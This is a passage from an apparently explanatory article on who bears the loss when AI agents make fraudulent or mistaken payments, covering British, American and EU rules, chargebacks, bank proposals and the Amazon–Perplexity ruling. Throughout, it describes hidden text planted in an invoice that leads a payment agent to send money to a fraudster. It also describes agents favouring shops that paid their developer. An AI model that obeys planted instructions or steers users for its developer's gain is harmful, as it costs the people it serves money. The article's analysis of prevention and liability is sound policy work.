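| Authorised, and the fraud rules don't apply | £950 | £0 | £0 |

(The range in the middle row arises because a bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim.)

British criminal law once had a similar gap, because courts doubted that anybody could deceive a machine. The Fraud Act 2006 closed it by covering false statements submitted to a system or device, with or without human intervention. The Act doesn't govern refunds, but it suggests that a short amendment could extend the reimbursement rules to payments by agents.

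An amendment wouldn't settle the harder question of whether a firm is grossly negligent when its agent makes a payment despite a bank's warning. Banks may refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example in ignoring a specific warning about the payment. British banks commonly check whether the name on an account matches the intended payee. If the bank warned that the names didn't match and the agent continued anyway, the firm's owner would never have seen the warning. The firm could reasonably argue that it bought the agent so that it wouldn't have to watch every payment, and the bank could reasonably argue that it did its job by giving the warning.

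Freshfields also warns that extending the equal split to AI agents could expose banks to significant losses, because agents can authorise so many payments so quickly. If the same planted text fooled 10,000 firms at £950 each, the refunds would cost up to £9.5 million. That gives banks a good reason to resist the change, but without it the firms would lose the £9.5 million themselves.

UK Finance (2025), the British banks' trade body, told regulators that it was unclear how existing liability principles apply to AI agents. The Treasury has since consulted on new payment rules that would cover payments by agents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Treasury wants to move more of the detailed requirements into the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook. The regulator could then change them without new legislation.

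### The same invoice in the United States and the EU

Suppose an American household lets an agent pay a plumber's $900 bill from its bank account, and hidden text redirects the money. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its main rule, Regulation E, limit a consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer, often to $50 if the consumer reports it quickly. (They protect personal accounts, so a small American firm would have to rely on other law.)

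Regulation E counts a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a card or access code to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If an agent, or the company that runs it, counts as such a person, the household loses the $900. If the agent counts only as the household's tool, the bank can argue that the household made the transfer itself. The household would then have to argue that the fraudster started the transfer, using the agent as an instrument. That argument fits the facts fairly well, but the rule wasn't written with planted text in mind.

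The United States also has no general equivalent of Britain's reimbursement scheme, so customers who lose a dispute over whether a payment was authorized usually bear the loss. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American banks, identifies a potential gap in how this law and the Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, apply to agents, but does not call for immediate new regulation.

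A credit card would protect the household better. The Truth in Lending Act caps losses from unauthorised use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the agent appeared to have the cardholder's authority, as it probably would. Cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that never arrived, regardless of who or what placed the order. An American whose agent bought a handbag from a copycat shop therefore has a good claim, even if the agent was authorised to buy it.

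A 2015 directive still governs refunds in the EU. Britain based its 2017 regulations on it, so the argument about consent is much the same in both places. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on a Payment Services Regulation, which would replace most of the directive after a transition period. The regulation would entitle customers to a refund if they were tricked by someone posing as their own bank. It would not cover the invoice case, where the fraudster posed as a supplier.

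Other parts of the agreement might help more. Banks must check that the payee's name matches the account number, and a bank that fails to check can be liable. The check would protect the firm if a mismatch stopped the payment, but not if the agent could still continue. Online platforms that leave fraudulent content up after being told about it may also have to repay banks for the resulting refunds. It is unclear whether this rule would cover a chatbot that recommends a copycat shop.

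### How a chargeback moves the loss

Suppose a shopper's agent pays a copycat shop $140 by card for a jacket that never arrives. The shopper complains to the bank that issued the card, which usually credits the $140 to the shopper's account. The issuing bank then uses the card network to recover the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. If the merchant contests the claim and the two banks can't agree, the network decides.

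If the copycat shop has closed its account and disappeared by then, its bank generally bears the loss. This gives the bank, which accepted the shop as a customer, a reason to investigate new shops and hold back some of their takings. Someone who pays a redirected invoice has no comparable right against the fraudster's bank unless a scheme like Britain's applies.

Who bears the loss depends heavily on why the shopper complains. A claim that goods never arrived works the same way whether a person or an agent ordered them. A claim that nobody authorised the purchase is harder to settle, because the bank must work out what the agent was allowed to do. If the issuing bank confirmed the cardholder's identity through 3-D Secure, the bank rather than the merchant normally bears the loss from a fraudulent order. If an honest shop delivered the jacket the agent ordered but the shopper wanted a different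 one, the shopper's only recourse may be the shop's returns policy.

Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* warns that traditional assumptions about intent, authentication and liability "no longer hold". Mastercard's response is largely to provide better evidence for disputes. Its *Verifiable Intent* says banks and merchants can use the signed record of a purchase to help resolve a dispute, while seeing only the details they need.

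Visa gives purchases by agents their own transaction identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. It also ties payment tokens to particular agents. These measures should make it easier to establish what happened, but they don't determine who bears the loss when a properly identified agent, acting within its limits, buys from a fraudster.

Shared technical rules for purchases by AI agents are also unfinished. In September 2026, the card-standards body EMVCo published a draft framework and invited comments. Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes the draft as "by no means a final set of rules".

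American Express has been bolder, with a representative telling American Banker, "We're standing behind the agents" (*Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce*). American Express issues many of its own cards and deals directly with many merchants, so it can absorb a disputed payment without first getting another bank to agree. The promise is most useful to cardholders if it also covers payments by an approved agent that followed planted instructions.

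### What six banks want

On 22 September 2026, Bank of America, Capital One, NatWest, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published a joint report, *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, warning that agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections. Customers worry about agents overspending or losing money to fraud, and "are not sure whether they will be protected", according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026).

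The banks object to agents that ask for card details and type them into websites, and to agents that steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. Both complaints are fair, because a full card number can be used almost anywhere and a stablecoin payment can't be charged back. The banks also have a commercial interest in the second complaint, since a customer who pays another way may not need their cards.

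They plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, and more openness about how agents make decisions. They also want a record of what the customer asked for and authorized, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). In the invoice case, such a record could show whether the firm had let its agent accept new bank details. It would be less useful if the instruction were as vague as "pay the invoices".

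Merchants may also bear the loss. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Крупные банки опасаются, что агенты искусственного интеллекта могут повысить риск мошенничества* that the banks expect agents to bring a surge in chargebacks and payment disputes. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* calls liability an unresolved question for British retailers. Under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol, the merchant remains responsible for refunds and chargebacks, even though OpenAI's software may have chosen the product. This arrangement is familiar when a parcel arrives late, but it is harder to defend when the agent misunderstood the customer and the shop did nothing wrong.

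In *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*, Consumer Reports asks how consent, loyalty and accountability will work when no human clicks "buy". Loyalty gets little attention in arguments about fraud. An agent that favours a shop because the shop paid the agent's developer can cost the user money even when no fraudster is involved, and a refund rule for scams wouldn't cover that loss.

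The banks may have spoken late, since payment and technology companies were already pressing ahead, as Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* Some banks may try to leave the risk with customers. In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, urged customers to understand the risks of a "liability transfer" when they deal with outside agents. By early December, regulators were reportedly examining whether banks' liability policies for agents were unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026).

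### Whose permission does an agent need?

A shop that expects to pay for agents' mistakes may prefer to keep them out. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order stopping the assistant in Comet, Perplexity's web browser, from operating inside customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order. The hacking law applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges held that the assistant was a tool, not a person, so it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

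Comet's technical design mattered to the ruling. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, which requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots of those pages to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026) reports that, on this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. An agent that opens the shop's pages from its developer's servers might therefore fare worse in court. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) also stresses that the court was answering a new question on the facts of this case.

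The judges thought a ban "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a young technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case continues in the lower court.

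The user's permission is enough to keep a browser agent like Comet from breaking the hacking law, so Amazon can't use that law against such agents. But a shop can still refuse to deal with them. Amazon can restrict agents in its terms of service, and later that month it blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

If a court applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to payments, it would treat an agent's payment as the user's own, which would help a bank justify refusing a refund. The ruling doesn't settle that question, because it interpreted a law on hacking. But an AI company that calls its agent a mere tool when a shop objects will find it harder to call the agent an independent decision-maker when a customer loses money, and the company has little reason to make that argument.

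### Who would work hardest to prevent the fraud?

A common approach in the economics of law puts a loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose 200,000 small firms use the same company's invoice agent, and the trick with hidden text costs 1,000 of them £950 each in a year, or £950,000 in total. The company could add ordinary code that refuses to take new bank details from an invoice until the firm has confirmed them separately. Suppose this costs £100,000 a year and prevents 80% of the losses, or £760,000.

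If the firms bear the loss, each expects to lose only £4.75 a year on average. Few would change supplier over that, and none can add the code to the company's product. The company loses nothing, so it may not bother. If it had to repay the victims, it would come out £660,000 ahead by adding the code. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the nuisance to firms whose suppliers really have changed banks.)

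| Who pays | What they would have reason to do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's provider | Test against planted text, and enforce payment limits in code | Users may set careless limits, and small providers may be unable to pay |
| The banks | Check names, and delay first payments to new accounts | They may block outside agents or delay many honest payments |
| The merchant | Describe goods accurately, and confirm unusual orders | Honest shops may refuse agents, while fake shops vanish before paying |
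| The user | Set tight limits, and choose a careful agent | Users can't inspect or repair the agent, and one loss may ruin a small firm |

No single party should bear the loss in every case. The agent's provider is best placed to stop the agent from following instructions contained in an invoice. But the provider can do little about a fraudster who opens an account under a false name, which the receiving bank might have noticed. The provider also should not have to pay if the firm using the agent ignored clear advice and gave it unlimited access to the firm's savings.

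Britain splits the cost of refunding fraud victims equally between the sending and receiving banks, and this rule could be adapted to include the AI agent's provider. The victim's bank would refund the loss quickly, then recover a share from the receiving bank. It would also recover a share from the provider if the agent had exceeded its recorded limits or followed instructions planted in text it read. The victim would not have to work out which company's software had failed, and each company would still have a reason to improve its own systems.

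Freshfields suggests that banks negotiate contracts with agent developers to share the risk, which would not require a new law. That could work for an agent a bank has approved, but many agents connect through the customer's browser, and their developers have no contract with the bank. Some users also run open models on their own computers, where there may be no provider to share the loss. For those payments, the loss would have to stay with the bank or the user, and banks that expect to bear it will have good reason to insist on low payment limits.
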